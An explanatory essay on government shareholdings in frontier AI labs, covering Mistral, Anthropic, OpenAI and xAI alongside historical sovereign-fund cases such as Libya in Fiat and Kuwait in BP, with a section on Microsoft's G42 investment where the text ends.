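# State equity in AI labs and the international competition over frontier AI

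## What it means for a state to own part of an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States are the best-known examples. Private investors and large technology companies paid for most of the early growth of these firms, but governments have since become shareholders too. Gulf and Singaporean state funds hold shares in American labs, and China's state AI fund has invested in the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Washington has started down the same road. It took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, as Contrary Research's *Intel and the Rise of US Tech Nationalization* (2025) recounts, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of itself, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

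A government has a state stake in a company when it owns shares, either directly or through a state-owned firm or a sovereign fund (an investment fund that belongs to a state). The size of the stake is a poor guide to its importance, because a government with 1% of a company can have more say over it than one with 10% if its shares carry stronger rights.

### What a share gives its owner

A share normally gives its owner part of the profits, part of the price if someone buys the company, and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders choose the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A big investor often negotiates for its own board seat, which also gives it access to company information, usually long before the public sees it.

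In the simplest company, these rights are proportional to shareholding, so a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the votes. But founders can issue themselves shares with ten votes each and everyone else shares with one vote or none. They can also grant a small investor a board seat by contract and refuse one to a larger investor.

The French lab Mistral AI illustrates how ownership and control can differ. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including the new money, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion, which works out to about 11% of Mistral. That made it the main shareholder, École Polytechnique (2025) reported. Yet Mistral's three founders together kept majority control, by the company's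 own account in an AFP story carried by Columbia Gorge News. If no founder owns more than ASML does, the three hold at most a third of the shares, so their majority must rest on extra votes or an agreement among shareholders. ASML also got a seat for its finance chief on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Capital Brief's *ASML becomes biggest Mistral shareholder*.

Governments that review foreign investments look at the rights attached to a holding as well as its size, and the American legal test of control depends on those rights.

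### The steps of state ownership

The most limited form of state ownership is a passive minority stake. The state owns a few percent, takes its share of any gain and leaves others to run the company. The stake in Mistral held by Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, is close to this. A state body holds 49.18% of Bpifrance alongside Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial group, according to EPIC Bpifrance's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Bpifrance (2025) lists Mistral's 2023 fundraising among its AI investments, and the bank took part in another round in 2025. It kept the sums it paid in Mistral's first two rounds confidential. Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI* objected to the secrecy, in part because a former French digital minister had helped to finance the start-up. If ASML was the largest shareholder in September 2025, Bpifrance's share was then below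 11%.

Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, warns the start-ups it finances about the free computing credits that American cloud companies offer, because the credits make it expensive to change supplier later. Its deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in April 2026 that it cannot forbid the credits because it is a minority investor. He said its representatives generally observe on the board and the companies make their own decisions. He was speaking of Bpifrance's start-ups in general, not of Mistral (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026).

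At the next level, the state has enough votes to influence decisions, or uses a board seat to pursue a policy goal. Bpifrance's Thierry Sommelet sits on the board of Campus IA, a company that is preparing a French site for one gigawatt of data centres. Bpifrance also has only a minority stake there, but it invested with instructions to keep the headquarters in France, attract French and European builders to the site, and see that research and teaching benefit. Sommelet told the deputies that the bank had negotiated a share of the project's financial returns for research and training. When they asked what guarantees it had obtained for French sovereignty, he replied that some of the commitments were part of the shareholders' agreement and that an answer might follow in writing. Outsiders often have trouble finding out what rights come with a state stake, because the important ones tend to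 be in a private contract.

A golden share is a small or special shareholding that carries a veto or other rights out of proportion to its size. Governments have kept such shares in companies they privatized to block unwanted sales. The most common example in debates about technology is China. According to Slatton's *When the Government Gets Into Business*, a critical blog post and so a rather thin source, the Chinese government holds as little as 1% of some major technology firms, which gives it a board seat and influence over major decisions. American usage is looser. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, a critique of state equity in AI companies, applies the name to any partial stake, which blurs the useful distinction between a golden share and an ordinary stake, such as 5% without special rights.

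A state with majority ownership can pick the board and, through it, the management, as the United States did with the carmaker General Motors in 2009. This is nationalization, which means a state taking majority ownership or full control of a company. The term fits only when the state is the company's own, so few people would call Campus IA, a building site in France, nationalized even though its majority holder is Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund MGX.

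The last form is direct operation, in which the state's own staff do the work. France offers a modest example in office software, where the government paid for three private projects to develop collaborative suites while Dinum, its digital directorate, built a competing one. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, relayed the companies' complaints about a kind of schizophrenia in the state, and Sophie Rémont of Bpifrance conceded that the firms were having to revise their business plans. For AI, people usually cite a much larger precedent, the Manhattan Project, in which the American government built the atomic bomb.

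### Home states and foreign states

Mistral raised a further €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Bpifrance remained among the investors and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg joined them, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). Investors in the round together bought at most about 14% of the company, and Luxembourg bought only part of that, but Mistral now has both its home state, France, and a foreign state among its shareholders.

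Kalash, who favours small public stakes, warns that a government with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or impose liability on it. He argues that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm barriers between the roles. France is already both a shareholder and a customer of Mistral. In May 2026 Caisse des Dépôts (2026) announced that it and its subsidiaries, including Bpifrance, would buy computing power and nearly 40,000 software licences from the company, in an arrangement that could expand to 100,000 users. A rival government may also take a home state's purchase of shares as a sign that the lab now works for the national security services, whatever the shareholders' agreement provides.

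When a foreign state owns part of a lab, the fear is instead that the lab will serve that state's interests. The foreign owner might learn technical secrets, or press the lab to build its data centres in one country rather than another. The French deputies raised such fears about Campus IA. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, could not see how French sovereignty gained from putting public money into a project whose data centres would belong to Emirati or American companies. Latombe asked how anyone could protect sensitive doctoral research there from the project's shareholders. Sommelet said he had no precise answer.

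Other governments also have different remedies in the two situations. When a state invests in a foreign lab, the host country can review the deal on security grounds and block it or attach conditions, a process called investment screening. Other governments have no such procedure when a state buys a stake in a lab at home. Rivals that object can protest, tighten their export rules or spend more on their own labs, and that last response is why state ownership comes up in arguments about an AI race.

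### Control without shares

States also direct labs in which they own no stake. Growing state control of this kind, through rules, contracts and access rights, is usually called soft nationalization. Private American companies lead the field, and those who expect soft nationalization in the United States argue that these companies' models will matter more and more for cyberwarfare, weapons and the balance of power. Because Washington treats military and technological superiority as a priority, they expect it to increase its control over the labs as the models improve.

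Proponents of this view think seizing the labs would be a clumsy way to do that. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have tied their AI work tightly to the rest of their business. A takeover would bring lawsuits and political resistance, and it would end the competition that American policymakers credit for the country's lead. The government has many less drastic options. It could station officials permanently in labs, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants, or require labs to get permission before very large training runs. It could require security clearances for key researchers and make labs check their customers as banks do. Proponents also count minority stakes and golden shares among the options, but they expect the government to combine whichever measures are enough for the circumstances and take full ownership only as a last resort. In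 one of their scenarios, the government fully buys out a biotechnology start-up whose AI has made it easy to design pathogens.

This seems right about the direction, but the end point is less certain. Trillion-dollar costs and legal barriers are serious obstacles for a government that sees AI as an ordinary industry, but a government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous might well find a way around them. Proponents reply that ownership is not the same as control, and that a state that already controlled the uses it cared about would gain little from owning the rest. People also tend to apply the term "nationalization" too broadly. Most industries are subject to reporting rules and some have government contracts, but nobody calls them nationalized.

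Events in 2026 have mostly followed the soft pattern. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an American executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day scheme for federal access to new models before release, with no licensing requirement. It also describes how the government directed a temporary restriction on Anthropic's model Fable 5 because it believed users could bypass the model's safeguards. Neither step gave the government shares in a lab. In China, the article finds "state steering" through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and it argues that a takeover could drive away the researchers a lab depends on. Analysts in each country nonetheless read the other's measures as militarization. Some Americans regard Chinese labs as nationalized in all but name, while Chinese analysts point to Anthropic engineers working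 inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service.

The effect of state ownership is harder to judge if a government can already see a model early and delay its release without owning a stake in the lab. The effect of a stake is then only what it adds to those powers.

### Why labs take the money and states offer it

For the labs, the main reason to accept state investment is the cost of computing. Part of Mistral's 2026 round is for computing infrastructure. Campus IA alone would draw 1.4 gigawatts, and Sommelet said demand was already three to four times what the site could supply. Caudoux told the inquiry that the American cloud giants invest 10 to 100 times as much as European companies can. Asked why France had let foreign investors in, he said the state could not have paid for the whole project and that he would have preferred French capital throughout.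 He added that France has no pension funds to fill the gap, so the private money often comes from America.

Kalash adds a political reason. AI companies face public hostility over jobs, copyright and concentrated wealth, and giving the public a few percent of their shares may harm them less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. On this view the shares are a kind of insurance for the companies, and they trouble him for the same reason.

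States have mixed motives, and financial return is usually one. Sommelet thought that MGX wanted a profitable investment in Campus IA and work for Khazna, an Emirati data-centre operator in which MGX holds shares, as part of a longer effort to prepare for the decline of oil. Bpifrance wanted computing capacity on French soil. Luxembourg seems to have wanted access and a local presence. More than a year before the share purchase, the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) announced an agreement that provided for Mistral to open offices in the country. Mistral's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) describes a separate contract for AI tools for the Luxembourg armed forces. Luxembourg therefore got access by contract before it became a shareholder, and the stake may add influence or may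 simply be a bet on the company's value.

### Three claims about national ownership

People who worry about competition between states over AI make three claims about what would happen if governments owned their frontier labs. The cases in the following sections bear on each claim.

The first claim is that state ownership would speed up the race, because public money would let labs build faster and rivals would treat every advance as a state project. In a race, each side cuts safety work or rushes for fear that the other will get there first. R Street argues instead that government ownership of technology companies reliably produces "stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". If that is right, a state-owned lab might slow down, though its rivals might speed up anyway.

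The second claim is that state ownership would make cooperation on safety harder, because governments would be bargaining over their own strategic property and would share less about it. Ownership might conceivably make cooperation easier instead, since a government that owns a lab can make promises on its behalf.

The third claim, which counts in favour of ownership, is that it would help the parties to an agreement verify that the others are complying. A government that owns a lab can order it to admit inspectors, whereas a private company might go to court to keep them out.

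## Libya in Fiat, Kuwait in BP: sovereign funds as instruments of policy

All three claims assume that a government can get something besides money from owning shares in a company. States have owned parts of foreign companies for long enough to check this. The think tank CEPA recounts that oil-exporting countries began buying into Western firms after oil prices jumped in 1973, and that this worried Washington enough for President Ford to set up CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments, in 1975. In two of the best-known purchases of the period that followed, Libya bought into the carmaker Fiat and Kuwait into the oil company BP, and both states eventually sold shares.

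### Libya and Fiat, 1976 to 1986

Fiat was short of cash in 1976, and Libya had plenty from oil. In December of that year Muammar Gaddafi's government invested about $400 million in the company. It bought a stake of more than 9% and placed two representatives on the 15-member board, according to Country Studies, a reference series. Few people in the West then thought of Gaddafi as a financier of terrorists, according to *Fiat's Silent Partners*, a Time article written a decade later. Fiat's chairman, Gianni Agnelli, told the magazine that at the time "everybody needed petrodollars".

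By 1986 Libya held 15.19% of Fiat and still had two directors on a board that had grown to 25 members. Fiat's head of public affairs, Roberto Nicolello, said the Libyans had never tried to influence the business and behaved "like Swiss bankers". Fiat had an obvious reason to say this, because it wanted American military contracts. But the American complaint was about something other than Libyan influence on the business.

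The Pentagon refused to give Fiat a $7.9 million contract for 178 Marine Corps earthmovers because the Reagan administration did not want American money to reach, even indirectly, a government that sponsored terrorism. Libya would receive its share of any profit however well its directors behaved. CFIUS had nothing to screen, since Fiat was an Italian company, so Washington used its power as a customer. The contract was tiny next to Fiat's annual sales of $18 billion, but Agnelli feared losing much larger ones, above all work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence.

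Fiat could not easily get rid of Libya as a shareholder. Agnelli had offered to buy the shares, but Libya had refused, in Nicolello's view because nobody else would accept Gaddafi's money. The Italian state could in theory have seized the shares, since Libya owed Italian creditors more than $800 million, but officials ruled that out as long as the two countries had diplomatic relations. Those relations were getting worse. American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986, Libya fired missiles at a US Coast Guard station on the Italian island of Lampedusa, and Italy expelled 19 Libyan diplomats. Fiat partly got round the Pentagon's objection by promising to run the work through a new trading firm in the United States, and it then won an order for combat tractors.

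In September 1986 Libya agreed to sell its 15% stake in Fiat for $3 billion, more than seven times its original investment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libya Sells 15% Stake in Fiat for $3 Billion* (1986). Deutsche Bank and the Italian bank Mediobanca took about two thirds of the shares to resell, and the Agnelli family's holding company took the rest, raising the family's stake to about 40%. It was unclear at the time why Libya had changed its mind, but analysts guessed that it needed cash because oil prices had slumped. The sale was worth more than half a year of Libya's oil exports.

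Libya therefore did very well as an investor. It is hard to name anything else that the Libyan state got from the shares.

### Kuwait and BP, 1987 to 1991

The British government sold its remaining shares in BP in October 1987, just as stock markets crashed. Over the next few months the Kuwait Investment Office, the London arm of Kuwait's state investments, bought the equivalent of almost exactly half the shares sold. It held 10.06% of BP by 19 November and 18.41% by 15 January 1988. These figures come from Moore's *BP* (1988), a confidential brief that a Treasury official prepared with other departments before ministers met Kuwait's oil minister. French, in *Inside the Kuwait Investment Office*, put the cost of the stake at $5 billion and noted that the office answered to no shareholders, trustees or parliament.

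BP, the British government and Kuwait were polite to one another in public. In a December letter, BP (1987) reminded a minister that the company and the government had agreed to welcome Kuwait as a long-term shareholder, but that BP had privately warned officials about any holding above 10%. Margaret Thatcher (1988), the prime minister, wrote in January that Kuwait had given assurances that it did not want control of BP or a role in managing it.

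Moore's brief, written eleven days after Thatcher's letter, was much less relaxed. Part of the concern was voting power. Under British company law some major decisions needed 75% of the votes cast, and since many shareholders never vote, a holding well below 25% could block them. With 18.41%, Kuwait could have done so at any meeting where holders of less than about 74% of the shares voted. By City custom, a shareholder with 20% could also expect a seat on the board. The government had given up its own position on BP's board and did not want another government to take it.

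Officials also worried about what Kuwait might do with its influence. As a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, it might one day press BP to pump less in the North Sea and Alaska to benefit its own production. BP and the government also shared confidential information. BP was selling the Saudi oil that paid for a large British export of Tornado fighters, for example, and a Kuwaiti director might learn the details. Kuwait might even use BP to lobby for the Royal Navy to protect more oil tankers in the Gulf. These concerns were hypothetical, and the Foreign Office conceded that Kuwait might well behave as an ordinary investor. But it thought the suspicion of interference might harm BP just as much as actual interference.

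That suspicion mattered most in the United States, where BP produced about 8% of the country's oil. The US government had earlier barred Santa Fe, an American company wholly owned by Kuwait, from getting exploration licences on government land. Congress was also considering a power to block foreign investment on national security grounds. Officials feared that a large Kuwaiti stake would give the American government a reason to treat BP the same way, much as the Libyan stake had caused trouble for Fiat.

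Ministers planned to ask Kuwait to stop buying BP shares, stay off the board and consult them before selling to anyone else. They had some reason to be careful, because Kuwait was considering buying about £1.1 billion of British tanks and armoured personnel carriers. But the Foreign Office judged that a quarrel over BP would not change Kuwait's pro-Western position, because Kuwait needed British political support and naval protection.

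Kuwait kept buying. By March 1988 it had passed 22% and said it would stop at 22.5%, according to *KIO Stake in BP Exceeds 22%* (1988) in MEES, an oil industry newsletter. In May the British government asked the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the competition authority, to investigate. Kuwait offered to limit its votes, but the Commission thought this would not protect the public enough. In October the government ordered Kuwait to cut its holding from 21.68% to 9.9% within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Tells Kuwait to Cut Its Investment in British Petroleum*. Kuwait said it was "extremely dissatisfied". In December the trade secretary extended the deadline to three years, which satisfied Kuwait, according to MEES's *Kuwait Satisfied with Extended Deadline for Sale of BP Stake* (1988).

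Under the final terms, listed in the UK government's *The Government of Kuwait and The British Petroleum Company plc* (1989), Kuwait had until 4 October 1991 to reduce its holding to 9.9% of the votes and had to keep it there afterwards. In the meantime it could buy no more shares and could cast no more than 9.9% of the votes, however many shares it still held. The figure was probably chosen because the competition authorities normally looked into any holding of 10% or more.

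Britain did all this with ordinary merger law. It had no golden share in BP, which the minister Norman Lamont told parliament would have been inappropriate in a company that had always been in the private sector (Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates). This made little difference, because a host country that dislikes a foreign state's holding can usually find a legal power to reduce it, even in a law written for another purpose.

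### Costa Rican bonds and the break with Taiwan

There is no proof that Libya bought shares in Fiat, or Kuwait in BP, for political reasons. By contrast, an agreement that a court made public proves that China bought Costa Rican government bonds for political reasons.

On 1 June 2007 the foreign ministers of Costa Rica and China signed a secret memo. Under its terms, reported in The Tico Times' *Secrecy Taints Ballyhooed Deals With China* (2008), Costa Rica would end about 60 years of relations with Taiwan and recognize Beijing. In return, China would buy $300 million of Costa Rican bonds, give $130 million in aid, and support the country's bid for a seat on the UN Security Council. Five days after the signing, President Óscar Arias called talk of a break with Taiwan speculation, then announced the break that night. The State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE), which manages China's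 currency reserves, then worth $1.8 trillion, bought the bonds. The Tico Times' *Deals with China Leaving Egg on Gov't's Face* (2008) reported that the parties had agreed to keep SAFE's name secret. In 2008 Costa Rica's constitutional court ordered the release of the agreement.

Bonds carry no votes, so China's favour to Costa Rica was in the terms of the loan. Costa Rica would pay 2% interest over 12 years, a lower rate than a fund seeking only returns would have accepted. Its finance minister, Guillermo Zúñiga, estimated that this saved the country about $90 million compared with ordinary borrowing, according to Gillian Gillers, a reporter at the same newspaper. Together with the aid, the saving meant that China was offering about $220 million for recognition.

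The purchase was SAFE's first for such a purpose, according to documents obtained by the Financial Times and summarized in China Economic Review's *Forex agency bought Costa Rican bonds*. The practice was old. Taiwan had paid for Costa Rican roads and housing for years, and Jerome Cohen, a China specialist at New York University, pointed out that the United States uses aid the same way.

### The Santiago Principles

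In October 2008, a month after the Costa Rican disclosure, a group of sovereign funds published a voluntary code in Santiago, Chile. Its 24 principles cover how a fund is set up, how it is run and how it invests. According to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), which maintains the code, the funds wanted to reassure the countries that received their money and to keep those markets open.

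Principle 19, whose text the Türkiye Wealth Fund and others reproduce, matters most here. Under it, a fund's decisions should aim for the best financial return for the risk and rest on "economic and financial grounds". A sub-principle allows exceptions if the fund sets out its other considerations in its investment policy and publishes them. The code therefore permits a fund to invest for political reasons if it discloses them. By this standard, the clearest fault in the Costa Rican purchase was its secrecy.

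Members assess their own compliance and publish the result, which the forum asks them to revise every three years, according to IFSWF's *Santiago Principles*. No outside body checks these assessments, which follow guidelines that members wrote with Tufts University's Fletcher School. IFSWF (2019) acknowledged that members had interpreted some of the principles differently and had not all reported on them completely. Funds face no penalty for a poor assessment or for leaving. Norway's fund, the Chilean funds and Singapore's Temasek helped to draft the code but have since left the forum, according to Global SWF's *Call for Action*, which also criticizes the lack of changes to the text in 15 years.

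Udaibir Das, a senior adviser to the forum, replies that critics misread the principles as rules on transparency, when they cover a fund's whole role in its country's economic management. That may be a fair description of the code, but it does not help a host country that wants to know why a fund is buying a particular company. The government still learns only what the fund chooses to publish, as Britain did with Kuwait in 1988.

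### What the statistics can show about motive

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examines 2,662 deals that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007, comparing funds that had politicians in their management with those that did not. Funds with politicians made 45% of their investments at home, against 31% for the others. The difference grows to about 41 percentage points in a regression that gives larger deals more weight and accounts for the use of outside managers.

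The researchers also found that funds with politicians involved bought into industries whose price/earnings ratios (the price investors pay for each dollar of profit) were about four points higher. Over the next year, the ratios in those industries fell by 4.2%, while the ratios in industries chosen by funds with outside managers rose by 2.3%. In the smaller set of deals where the target was a listed company, the politicians' choices returned 16% less over six months. Measured by profits relative to assets, the difference in performance was not statistically significant.

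This is decent evidence that politicians pull funds towards expensive investments at home, probably to support local firms. Bernstein and his co-authors say they cannot prove causation. They knew who ran each fund only as of 2008, so a fund that politicians joined in 2006 counts as political in every earlier year. The study also offers little evidence about foreign policy, because its data start too late to include Libya's purchase of Fiat shares. The data also leave out bonds and minority stakes bought on the open market, so they would miss much of what Kuwait and China did.

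*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compares the stock market's reaction to 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign funds with its reaction to 5,975 purchases by private investors, from 1980 to 2012. It measures the reaction by the abnormal return, the change in the share price around the announcement beyond what the market as a whole would explain. The average abnormal return was 4.82% when the buyer was private and 0.84% when it was a sovereign fund.

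Much of the gap arises because sovereign funds buy into larger and more profitable companies than private investors do, and take smaller stakes. After adjusting for these differences, Bortolotti and his co-authors still found a discount of 1.31 percentage points, worth more than $60 million per purchase. Over the next three years, the companies that sovereign funds had bought into also fell behind those that private investors had bought into, in both profitability and sales growth.

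The discount may arise because shareholders expect the state to interfere, or because they expect it to avoid challenging bad managers for fear of a political row. Bortolotti and colleagues found larger discounts where politicized funds bought large stakes and where a fund took a seat on the board, which fits the first explanation. The discount was smaller for funds with more independence from their governments, most notably Norway's. But funds had gained a seat in only 53 of the 355 cases in which the researchers could identify the directors, mostly at companies in their own countries. *Taming Leviathan*, a follow-up by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, found a deeper discount for domestic deals and for funds from non-democratic states. Both sets of results suggest more interference at home than abroad. However, a share price reflects what investors expect a fund to do, which is weak evidence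 of why it bought.

*Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) is the most direct test of whether foreign policy influences sovereign funds' investments. It uses a two-stage model, which first estimates whether a fund invests in a country at all and then how much. Political relations mattered a good deal for the first decision and less for the second. Funds preferred countries with which their own governments had weaker relations, whereas ordinary foreign investors tend to avoid such countries because a quarrel between governments puts their money at risk. Knill and colleagues conclude that funds act at least partly on non-financial motives. *Determinants of Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment in Private Equity*, which covers 50 funds and 903 companies, reports a similar result for stakes in unlisted firms.

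A government might buy into unfriendly countries to gain influence or repair relations there, but ordinary investment reasons could also explain the purchases. Many of the largest funds belong to Gulf monarchies and China, and many of the world's largest stock markets are in Western democracies. Any sensible fund from Abu Dhabi or Beijing would buy there, even if its government had cool relations with those countries for unrelated reasons. A better test would compare sovereign funds with private investors who face the same choice of markets. An OECD working paper, *Are Sovereign Wealth Funds' Investments Politically Biased?*, did roughly this, using mutual funds as the benchmark, and found that the two groups' choices did not differ greatly. Such statistics can reveal a pattern that needs explaining, but establishing the motive for a particular deal usually takes a document like the Costa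 Rican memo.

### Votes, money and the host government

Votes mattered least in these cases. Libya had two directors on Fiat's board for a decade and apparently never used them. Kuwait came close to a blocking vote at BP, but there is no sign that it tried to block anything, and Britain took away most of its voting power.

The reactions of other governments had much larger effects. The Pentagon's refusal to buy earthmovers gave Fiat a reason to want Libya out, and the British order more than halved Kuwait's stake. Both governments reacted to the owner's identity, before it had done anything with its shares. This counts against the idea that a foreign state can quietly steer a large Western company through a minority stake. A company can also suffer for its shareholder's politics even if the shareholder is passive.

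Investors had influence while the other side still needed their money. Fiat admitted two Libyan directors when it was short of cash, and Costa Rica changed its foreign policy for cheap loans and aid. But a shareholder cannot ask a company for its money back. It can only sell the shares to someone else, so it loses most of its bargaining power once it has paid. By 1986 Fiat was making record profits and wanted Libya to leave. China kept more of its leverage by paying in instalments. It bought $150 million of the bonds in January 2008 and was due to buy the rest a year later. When the court forced the disclosure in between, Zúñiga suggested that the second purchase might not happen. The purchase went ahead, but for some months Costa Rica had a reason to keep China happy.

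A frontier lab is more like Costa Rica than BP in this respect. It raises money every year or so to pay for computing, and existing investors, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX or the Qatar Investment Authority, can decide each time whether to buy more shares.

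## Gulf and Singaporean state funds in American AI labs

Anthropic raised money three times between September 2025 and May 2026, and two sovereign funds, Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), bought shares each time. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, joined the last two rounds and has also invested in two of Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

MGX is unusual among sovereign funds because a security official chairs it. Abu Dhabi launched the fund in 2024 with two founding partners, the state investment company Mubadala and the technology group G42. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). He also chairs G42.

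Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) carries the state news agency's account of an October 2026 meeting of MGX's board. Tahnoon and his colleagues, including Peng Xiao, who runs G42, noted revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. They also discussed using some existing holdings to raise cash for early investors. The board of any private investment firm might have had the same agenda, though a state news agency would be unlikely to report anything more revealing.

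Some of the money MGX invests is not Abu Dhabi's. In mid-2026 MGX closed a $49 billion fund for AI investments, one of the largest ever, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). The fund's investors include other sovereign funds in the region, pension funds and large institutions, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. When MGX buys shares through this fund, outside investors get part of the profit, but a company that Abu Dhabi controls makes the decisions.

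### Rounds and valuations

The table lists the main purchases. The figures for Anthropic's private rounds come from the finance magazine Institutional Investor and from Darasha's report on QIA for the business site Zawya. GIC (2026) announced its part in the September and February rounds, and a later GIC statement (2026) lists the main investors in the May round.

| Sale of shares | Amount | Valuation | State investors |
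|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | GIC, QIA |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | not announced | MGX |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC (lead), MGX (co-lead), QIA |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX (co-lead) |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | GIC (co-lead), MGX, QIA, Temasek |
| Anthropic's stock market listing, November 2026 | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion | MGX |

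A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms of a round, while a co-lead mostly commits a large sum. Temasek is Singapore's other state investor. QIA has also bought into xAI, as has HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, according to Semafor. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and has since gone public, so states that invested in xAI may now own SpaceX shares.

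### How much MGX owns, and what it can vote on

None of the three funds has published what percentage of any lab it owns. Anthropic's amended share filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the listing, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives no figure for a sovereign fund.

MGX probably owns between 1.1% and 5% of Anthropic. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that its stake showed a gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). The listing price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the closing price. MGX's gain alone was 1.1% of that, and its stake must be larger because it also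 includes the money MGX invested. A 5% stake would have been worth $88 billion and would have cost MGX about $68 billion, more than its entire $49 billion fund. If MGX had doubled its money, it would own about 2.3%.

A 2.3% stake brings very little power at Anthropic. Class A shares, the company's ordinary voting shares, have one vote each, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board through its own shares. Amazon's and Google's shares generally have no votes. If MGX owns 2.3% of the company, all in Class A shares, it has roughly 1.6% of the votes on general matters and none in the election of the directors chosen by the trust. Mowshowitz (2026),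 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust.

Foreign states are no closer to control at the other two labs. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and all other investors and employees together 47%. The foundation appoints the company's directors. At SpaceX, Musk held most of the votes before the listing.

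The funds' announcements of these investments do not mention a board seat, a veto or special access to models. Private side agreements could exist, but any contractual right to see a private company's accounts usually ends when the company lists its shares, after which the state has the same information as other shareholders. CEPA notes that even when the American government approves a foreign investment, the company may be barred from sharing controlled technology with the investor.

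That leaves the power to withhold money from the next round, which was the main source of influence in the Fiat and Costa Rican cases. Anthropic's listing has weakened that power. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it. The listing brought in about $79 billion more, and Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing and will need more money, but it can now raise it from public investors. Its suppliers look more influential than the state funds, because it cannot replace their chips and data centres as easily as a sovereign fund's money. Alongside the listing, Anthropic arranged a private sale of $26 billion in non-voting shares to seven companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026)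 names Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC among them.

### What Abu Dhabi wants besides a return

A $20 billion gain may be reason enough to own Anthropic shares, but the UAE also wants to become a centre for AI, as a source of income after oil. To do that it needs advanced chips, and the United States has required a licence to export them to the Gulf since October 2023. Abu Dhabi has money and cheap energy, so its main constraint is American permission.

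In May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced an AI campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 is building the first gigawatt, with OpenAI as a partner. A preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In return, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The licences that followed covered fewer chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top-end chips each.

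MGX's shares in OpenAI may have helped to bring the partners together, but a shareholder vote could not have secured the chips. Washington issues the licences, and it received something in return. The shares fit into a wider effort to tie the Emirates to American technology companies. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's listing came as an Emirati delegation was seeking closer links with American firms. MGX has also bought the American operator Aligned Data Centers with partners, and committed a further $5 billion to expand it.

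Singapore's aims are less clear. GIC calls itself a "global institutional investor" and says its Anthropic holding is part of a strategy of backing companies from their early years onward. Nothing it has published suggests that Singapore asked for anything beyond the investment.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

The best evidence of a political bargain comes from an American company's investment in an Emirati one. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake of undisclosed size. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud.

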